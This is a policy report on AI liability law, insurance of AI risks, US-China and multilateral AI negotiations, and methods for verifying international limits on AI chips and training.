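Legislatures can settle some of these questions faster than courts. US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable mainly if they changed it substantially or misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of their tools, provided the developers published enough about their models. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Durbin did not seek re-election, so the AI LEAD Act would need a new lead sponsor if it were reintroduced after that.

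States have done more. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (AB 316) and has let people sue companion chatbot operators that break the state's safety rules, for at least $1,000 per violation (SB 243). A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models.

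Legislative counsel, the lawyers who draft bills for members of any party, decide how much an AI liability law will do in practice. If the bill makes a "developer" liable, they must specify whether that includes a hospital that further trains a downloaded model on its own records. They must also choose who carries the burden of proof and check that the bill doesn't accidentally cancel an older right to sue. Legal scholars supply many of the ideas and later file briefs about how the law should be interpreted.

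The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants won't have to prove negligence. They can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted personal data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

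This would have helped with much of what slows the American cases. But unless a country has removed the defence, companies can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is attractive to developers of models that no one fully understands. The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software must use other national or EU law.

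In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. Lawyers who advise on these claims therefore still have to know 27 national legal systems.

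### How insurers price a risk with few losses

An actuary estimates what a large group of customers will cost, and an underwriter decides whether to insure a particular one, at what price and on what conditions. They can learn from millions of past accidents when insuring cars, but for AI they have only a few years of claims, many of them settled secretly.

Actuaries estimate a new risk by starting with claims data from a similar one. Suppose an insurer wants to cover companies whose chatbots give customers wrong information. Each year, 2% of customers made claims on its older policies for software suppliers, and the actuary chooses to treat that record as equivalent to observing 100 companies for one year and seeing two claims. The insurer then covers 200 companies that use chatbots for a year and gets one claim. The combined estimate is three claims in 300 company-years, or 1% a year. The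 new data alone would suggest 0.5%, but one claim is too few to rely on.

If the average claim costs $400,000, the expected cost is $4,000 per customer. An insurer that needs 40% of the premium for expenses, capital and profit would charge about $6,700.

The insurer could still go bankrupt at that price. Car accidents are mostly independent, but all 200 companies may use the same model, so one bad update could make every chatbot give the same wrong answer in the same week. The claims would total $80 million, or about 60 years of premiums. The underwriter asks each applicant which model it uses, what the system may do without human approval and whether it keeps logs. The policy will probably limit the total that the insurer pays for failures of any one model, and the insurer may pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

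Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks, while others have seen a market for that coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from certain policies.

| Company | Position by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers | Offered optional exclusions of generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026 |
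| W. R. Berkley | Drafted an exclusion of almost any claim connected with AI from policies for directors and professionals |
| AIG | Sought permission for exclusions but said it had no plans to use them |
| Munich Re | Had sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised |
| Armilla | Sold AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London |
| AIUC, an American start-up | Tested AI agents against its own standard and arranged insurance for them |

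Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so a company may be covered for AI-related harm without having paid for it, or may discover after an accident that the insurer disputes the coverage. This will create years of work for insurance lawyers and for people who can test an AI system well enough to tell an underwriter whether the applicant's answers are true.

Insurance cover for AI is currently small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of a $10 billion loss. Compulsory cover on the scale of the example would need a shared pool, a government guarantee or a much bigger insurance market.

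### Lawsuits or rules in advance?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four conditions for choosing between the two, and they are still a good way to organise the argument. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and when it would be expensive to supervise everyone to prevent a few accidents. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm, and when they might never be sued because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace.

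AI developers know more about their models than any official, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge without waiting for a rule. Liability seems well suited to injuries like those in the chatbot cases, where the victim is known and the conversation was saved, provided the defendant is solvent. It is poorly suited to cases where a stranger uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital and nobody can tell which model it was. It is least suited to a disaster that kills millions of people, because no sum could compensate them, the company would be bankrupt, and there might be no working court to hear the case.

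Opponents of wider liability worry that it will discourage innovation, and evidence from medicine partly supports them. In *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, the economists Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell sharply after the suppliers of their materials faced a surge in liability risk. But in an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, they found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were followed by less patenting of medical devices, perhaps because demand for safer devices fell. AI differs from medicine, but the two results suggest that it matters who is liable. Claims against suppliers of general-purpose components, such as cloud computing, are the most likely to discourage useful products. The Florida court's requirement of substantial participation gives these suppliers some protection.

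American claimants have begun to use lawsuits as a substitute for regulation that applies before harm occurs. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked a San Francisco court to block several companies from developing dangerous models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*. The eight states that sued in October want a ban on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can guarantee that those models respect human values. OpenAI replied that it would work with the states on policies for the whole industry rather than a single company.

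Its argument is self-serving but has some merit. A judge hears only the evidence that the parties bring, has no engineers on staff, and can bind only the defendants. An order against OpenAI might send its customers to a competitor. Still, a court can act while a legislature is deadlocked, and discovery may bring out documents that a regulator would not have thought to request. A lawyer who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could do useful work on either side, but an ordinary injury case is probably better training, because it requires establishing what a developer knew, when it knew it, and what a safer design would have cost.

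## International coordination: how agreements are negotiated

An American court's order against OpenAI doesn't bind a developer in Hangzhou, and a foreign government can wait months for a warning, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. A government that wants earlier warnings has to persuade other governments to promise them.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the fallout before the Soviet government had told anyone. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country that has a serious nuclear accident to notify any other country that may be affected. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.

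### From a position to a text

Suppose Kenya wants a similar promise on AI in the declaration of the next AI summit, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027. A desk officer, the official who follows a subject day to day, writes the first paper. It sets out the wording Kenya would like, a weaker version it could accept and anything it must refuse. The desk officer then clears the paper with other ministries. The central bank may want quick warnings because so many Kenyans pay by phone, while the defence ministry may not want to report on its own systems.

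A science adviser has to tell the negotiators what counts as an incident. If every chatbot error counts, Kenya's officials will receive thousands of notices and ignore them. The promise wouldn't cover the Medicare breach if only deaths count. The adviser might suggest counting any case in which an AI system enters a computer network without permission or its operator can't stop it.

The host circulates a first full text, called a zero draft. Governments send back amendments, and a secretariat official merges them, putting every disputed word in square brackets. Kenya's sentence might come back like this:

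*[States] [Participants] [shall] [should] [are encouraged to] notify [affected States] [the host] of serious AI incidents [within 72 hours] [without undue delay] [as appropriate].*

The brackets allow 36 versions of one sentence. Negotiators argue about the brackets in the meeting room but make many of their deals outside it. Kenya's negotiator might find that China wants a reference to the United Nations. At a press conference in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The Americans would resist anything that sounded like UN control. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The negotiator could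 offer to "recall the work of the United Nations on AI", which mentions the UN without giving it any power, and ask both delegations to accept the 72 hours in return.

Formal sessions have interpreters, but small groups often negotiate in English, which is harder for delegates who speak it as a third language. Once negotiators have resolved the disputed passages, which are marked with brackets, the host may use a silence procedure, under which the text is final unless a government objects by a deadline. A desk officer in Nairobi, for example, may have one night to get a minister's approval.

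Once governments have agreed, someone has to collect a telephone number from each of them, write a form for notices and check whether anyone answers. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises to test this under the nuclear convention. If no secretariat official has that task for AI, the promise may fail the first time a government needs it.

### One verb

The verb in Kenya's sentence determines how much a government can complain when another government stays silent. Suppose the United States had accepted the sentence with the 72-hour limit, and an American official learned in June of a breach in Kenya but didn't tell the Kenyan government until September.

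| Wording | Duty | What Kenya could do in September |
|---|---|---|
| "shall notify" | A legal obligation, if the text is a treaty in force | Accuse the United States of breaking international law and use any procedure the treaty provides for disputes |
| "should notify" | A recommendation that governments are expected to follow | Ask for an explanation at the next meeting |
| "are encouraged to notify" | An invitation | Express disappointment |

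A treaty lawyer also reads the rest of the text, because it can weaken the word "shall". "Shall" creates no legal duty in a summit declaration that the signatories don't intend to be binding. "Shall notify, as appropriate" is little stronger than "should", because each government decides what is appropriate. A government can only pass on what it knows, so a country that accepts "shall" may need a domestic law requiring its companies to report to it quickly.

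A single verb nearly blocked the Paris climate agreement. On the last day of the talks in December 2015, American lawyers found "shall" in a sentence on developed countries' emission targets where they had expected "should". A binding target would probably have required the approval of the US Senate, which President Obama couldn't get. A secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and ministers adopted the agreement shortly afterwards.

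The Chinese text of that sentence uses 应当 (*yingdang*) for "should". Chinese statutes use the same word for mandatory duties, so a reader trained in Chinese law could easily read the recommendation as an obligation. Lawyers and translators have to compare the versions before adoption because the texts in a treaty's official languages normally have equal authority.

### Where governments negotiate

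Kenya's desk officer could take the sentence to several other bodies, which differ a great deal in what they can produce.

| Channel | Members | Legal force | Output | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | None | Declarations and voluntary company commitments | A temporary team in the host government |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None | Joint tests and shared methods | Employees of the member institutes; Britain coordinates |
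| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None | A yearly report on the evidence | Panel members, with support from UN officials |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | None | A summary by the two chairs | Diplomats and UN officials |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Binding on them once in force | Legal duties and reports on compliance | Treaty lawyers and a secretariat in Strasbourg |
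| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated | None | A scientific report without policy recommendations | About 100 experts and a secretariat at UK AISI |

At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, and it contains much less about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley declaration. This is partly because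 India chose a wider agenda, but each additional government can also ask for weaker wording.

The international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States and Kenya, is the best place for a science adviser to settle what counts as an incident, because testers there can agree on a definition without committing their governments to act on it. In December 2025, members changed "AI safety institutes" in the network's name to "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

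The UN bodies include everyone, which makes them slow and limits what they can say. Negotiators spent months in 2025 on the resolution that created them. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military AI and to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, losing 117 to 2. The resolution also scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

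The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, negotiated the only treaty on the list. It comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. One of the hardest disputes was over whether the treaty should cover private companies, which American negotiators resisted. Under the final text, each party must address the risks from companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". This compromise kept more countries in the negotiations, but the duty may differ considerably between countries that ratify the treaty.

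### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could do more than a declaration signed by ninety countries. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led by diplomats and national security officials. They resumed them in September 2026 during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

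At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The statements otherwise match closely, and both include the phrase "risks and benefits" and a next meeting in November.

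The difference in names is probably harmless, because both names cover the same talks. A China specialist would still point it out to an American drafter, who might otherwise put "super intelligence" into a joint document and delay it by a week. The drafter would also need to know that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". If an American proposes talks on AI safety to discuss runaway agents, a Chinese reader may think the proposal is about foreign spies.

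More importantly, neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked who would be at each end of the line. Even if the governments agree on a channel, one side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

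In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researcher Christopher LaRoche described the kind of case the channel is for. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one country, it is unclear how the other government would show that it hadn't ordered an attack, since a guilty government would also say it was an accident. A science adviser could prepare by working out which of the developer's records would be convincing without revealing how the model works. An official would have to get the developer's consent in advance, since nobody will have time to negotiate it during a crisis.

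The armed forces already have their own channels. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At the September summit, China and the US had also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The people designing the AI channel could draw on those officers' years of experience with contact lists and test calls.

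### The November exchange

Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported in September that Bessent had named Shenzhen, which hosts November's Asia-Pacific summit, as the place for the next AI discussion. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

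Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, had reported that the dialogue itself would take place on 27 November and that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session on that date. The two sides met their deadline if the presidents' conversation counts, but there is no public evidence that they did if the promise meant a working session between the teams.

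The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said both presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. The Czech site also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

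In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower but clearer, since a nuclear launch is easier to recognise than a "major" operation. A treaty lawyer would want a definition of "major" and a joint text before treating Bessent's version as a commitment by China.

The trade setting makes bargaining easier in some ways, because the same officials handle tariffs, minerals and chips, but it also exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. Bessent's Treasury helped write the November rule on remote access to chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The ministry then extended its pause on mineral export curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 1 December the two governments were arguing about an American warning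 to companies that operate in China, but Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami later that month, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

### Track 2

Experts can discuss a difficult subject long before their governments are ready to. In a Track 2 dialogue, they don't formally represent anyone, so they can try out ideas that an official couldn't raise without appearing to concede something. When serving officials join, organisers usually call the dialogue Track 1.5.

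Think tanks, universities and small nonprofits run most of these meetings. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held meetings on AI and national security since 2019, and participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Senior scientists from China and the West meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, explains Chinese safety work to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese developers.

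A programme manager at one of these organisations invites perhaps ten people from each side, including a few whom ministers will listen to afterwards. The manager arranges visas, commissions short papers and finds interpreters who know the technical vocabulary. Participants normally agree not to attribute remarks to named people. The organisers then write a summary both sides can accept, and participants brief their own governments separately. The job would suit someone who writes well in Chinese and English and doesn't need public credit.

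Some of the preparation for the November talks is visible. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed Track 2 participants and people from go-between organisations, along with a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) listed three subjects for November:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
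- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't
- how to fit the AI talks into wider exchanges, with more countries taking part

A Chinese source close to the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left specific questions for November. An existing glossary or draft definition of "incident" is useful at this point, since officials with six weeks to prepare won't write one from nothing. The short deadline doesn't prove that they used one. Governments rarely say where their wording came from, and the people who organise Track 2 dialogues have an interest in believing that the dialogues are valuable.

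State senator Jerry McNerney suggested that California could build trust with China before Washington does. A state can't make treaties, but it can sign non-binding memorandums, as California has done with China on climate.

Other meetings mix politics, business and research. The Chinese Communist Party's international department hosted a US-China party dialogue in Beijing on 12 November with American politicians, strategists and business people (谢, 2026, *中美这场最新对话传递怎样信号*). Such meetings cover more than AI, but a China specialist may learn there which Chinese officials are gaining influence. Chinese participants in any of these kinds of meeting may need permission to attend and may stay close to official positions, so an American who hears the same phrase from four professors can't assume they formed that view independently.

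### China specialists and officials from other countries

Besides translating, China specialists work out before a meeting which Chinese ministry can deliver what. Trade officials lead the current dialogue, but the cyberspace regulator supervises AI services and the military answers to a party commission, so He Lifeng's team may be unable to promise anything about weapons. During the meeting, the specialists listen for wording that departs from the usual formula. Afterwards, they compare the two public accounts line by line, as with the military promise in November.

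Chinese officials need people who can do the same for Washington. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices". That understates the inconsistency, since the Commerce Department distanced itself from its own chip rule.

A country with no frontier company to restrain still has a place in these talks. It may host data centres, its hospitals may suffer the next breach, and it has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told leaders in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reported.

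Officials from such countries often run the negotiations, partly because the big powers don't see them as rivals. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the UN resolution, and those of El Salvador and Estonia chair the Global Dialogue. A chair decides the order of discussion and proposes compromise wording, which can shape a text more than a speech by a large delegation. But a small mission to the UN may have only one diplomat for AI, cybercrime and several other subjects, facing an American or Chinese team with its own lawyers. That diplomat does best by choosing one sentence that matters at home, like Kenya's, and finding ten other small countries to support it. A science adviser on loan from a university would also help a lot.

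### Can rivals agree?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. The case against a treaty does not depend only on the present leaders. Suppose each country can either hold back from dangerous training or race ahead. In the table, a higher number is better, and the American result comes first.

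| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China would each prefer both holding back, which gives them 3 points each, to both racing, which gives them 1 each. But each country gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back doesn't change this unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

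The numbers leave out accidents. Suppose that if either country races, the risk of a disaster costs both of them c points. Racing against a country that holds back now gives 4 − c, which is worse than 3 if c is more than 1. If q is the chance that the other side keeps its promise, holding back is the better choice when

q > 1 / c

With c = 2, each government must think the other is more likely than not to hold back, while with c = 4, a 25% chance is enough. If c is 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough. Much of the dispute over feasibility is therefore about how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Trump called it "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, which implies a low c. Xi has said in a speech that AI should be "always under human control", but that doesn't show what he would give up to keep it under control.

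The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is good evidence that rivals can agree. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to eliminate a class of missiles while they still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from each side watching the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

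Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it, and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, so Moscow could expect to keep the advantage of cheating. AI resembles biology more than missiles because a laboratory or a data centre can serve peaceful and dangerous purposes with the same equipment. A treaty to limit training would need a way to check compliance in order to raise q.

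The present US-China agenda requires much less. A government gives up little by answering a telephone or explaining how it tests for bioweapons risks, and it gains a little even if the other side is unhelpful. Chan's doubts about a treaty don't rule out these steps. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri has proposed that the two governments discuss a harder subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that could delay a product, so it would better show whether either government will give something up for safety.

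## Checking that countries keep an AI agreement

A country is more likely to keep a promise to limit AI training if it expects to be caught breaking it. In the simple game between the United States and China, each country gets 3 points if both hold back. A country that races in secret gets 4 points, or only 1 if the other finds out in time and races too. If the chance of detection is d, cheating earns an average of 4 − 3d points, which is less than 3 when d is more than one third. Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, could therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating if it catches the rest early.

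Verifiers have to find out who holds large numbers of chips, where the chips are and how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that developers made their declared models in the way they claim, that those models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden stock of chips. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so closely monitoring known data centres achieves little if it can easily build a secret one.

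### How many hidden chips matter?

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that an H100 achieves 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Together, 20,000 of them perform

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18

operations a second. They would need about 146 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A hidden stock of 2,000 would need about four years.

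Hidden chips become a bigger problem as algorithms improve. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 operations and algorithms stayed the same, 2,000 hidden chips would be a minor problem and 20,000 a serious one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

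| Hidden chips | Algorithms of today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 146 days | 49 days | 16 days |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 163 days |
| 200 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

A cheat could also finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. With 2,000 chips, a developer who started training today would finish in four years, while one who waited 16 months and then trained for 11 would finish in 27 months.

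Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Their draft treaty therefore sets much lower limits. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring above 10^22, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. A hidden stock of 2,000, costing about $63 million at the same price, could reach the upper limit in about two weeks.

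The draft also bans research into better algorithms, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. This ban may be the hardest part to verify, since researchers can devise better algorithms without buying chips. MIRI's team hopes to verify compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, since probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

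### Finding the chips

Verification normally starts with declarations. Operators of nuclear sites send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of their nuclear material, giving its type, quantity and location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes an equivalent for data centres that would list chips, servers, networking hardware and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it. A government can leave things out of its declaration, but the declaration is still useful because any data centre missing from the signed list is a violation, whatever its chips are used for.

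Sales records are one way to test the list. Very few companies make advanced chips and the memory that goes with them, so verifiers could track new chips from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary companies that nobody has asked, but a million chips would be enough for fifty hidden clusters of 20,000. Records also miss chips that smugglers move with forged papers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate document checks low for effectiveness and expect them to catch mainly unsophisticated cheats.

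Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. So satellites would probably spot 20,000 chips in one place but not 2,000, especially if the owner spread them over twenty containers. Data centres also show up in electricity records as a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and the records have to come from a foreign power company.

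The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Some researchers have suggested that governments could hide chips under the sea, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether this would work at the scale needed for frontier training.

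On-site inspectors can count and test chips much as export control officers do, and they need to check only a random sample. Suppose a data centre declares 20,000 chips but has secretly moved 2,000 elsewhere. Each serial number the inspectors pick at random has a 10% chance of belonging to a missing chip, so 29 picks give them a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip's number. If only 200 chips are missing, they need about 300 picks for the same chance. Inspectors could also avoid travelling by requiring the owner to send the chosen chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours, a method Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective.

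Sampling works only for listed chips, and inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspection is ready to use now but takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Whistleblowers can reveal both hidden sites and forbidden uses of known ones. If each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it, a project with 100 staff has an 87% chance of exposure, while one with 10 staff has an 18% chance. A government could lower those chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Because of this, Baker and colleagues can't say how well whistleblower programmes would work, though they consider them relatively simple to set up.

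Monitoring devices can detect violations without relying on someone brave enough to report them. The simplest kind measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip to a server in Singapore is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. The method misses chips that are switched off or in a warehouse, and anyone who takes over a trusted server can fake the result.

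Other devices are meant to check what the chips compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a conference paper from June 2026, proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The paper does not cover undeclared data centres. Sensors could also estimate a site's total computation from its power use, but small violations could fall within the margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, an estimate accurate to within 2% could miss the work of 2,000 chips.

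### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Determined governments could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have solved many problems. The study covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so the methods may not catch a small project.

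*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Countries would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could check samples of each other's work without revealing secrets. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites.

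MIRI's team, by contrast, believes its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different things of governments. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. Harack and colleagues want a scheme that armies and intelligence agencies could accept while continuing to use AI in secret. MIRI's version is therefore easier to engineer but much harder to negotiate, and MIRI's team accepts that the political will doesn't exist.

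Neither approach solves the problem of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding secret ones. That may be partly because monitoring is easier to research, but a government worried about cheating will probably ask about the secret sites first.

### Are chips like uranium?

AI chips are like enriched uranium in some ways. Both are physical goods that dangerous projects need in large quantities, both come from a few very complex plants that would be hard to hide, and inspectors can count both.

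Uranium gives off radiation, and tiny traces on a wall can show that someone has handled it, but chips leave no such trace. Uranium's enrichment level also helps show what it is for, while the same chip can be used to plan bus routes or train a forbidden model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA can keep the same definition of a "significant quantity" for decades. The equivalent quantity of chips could shrink by two thirds every year.

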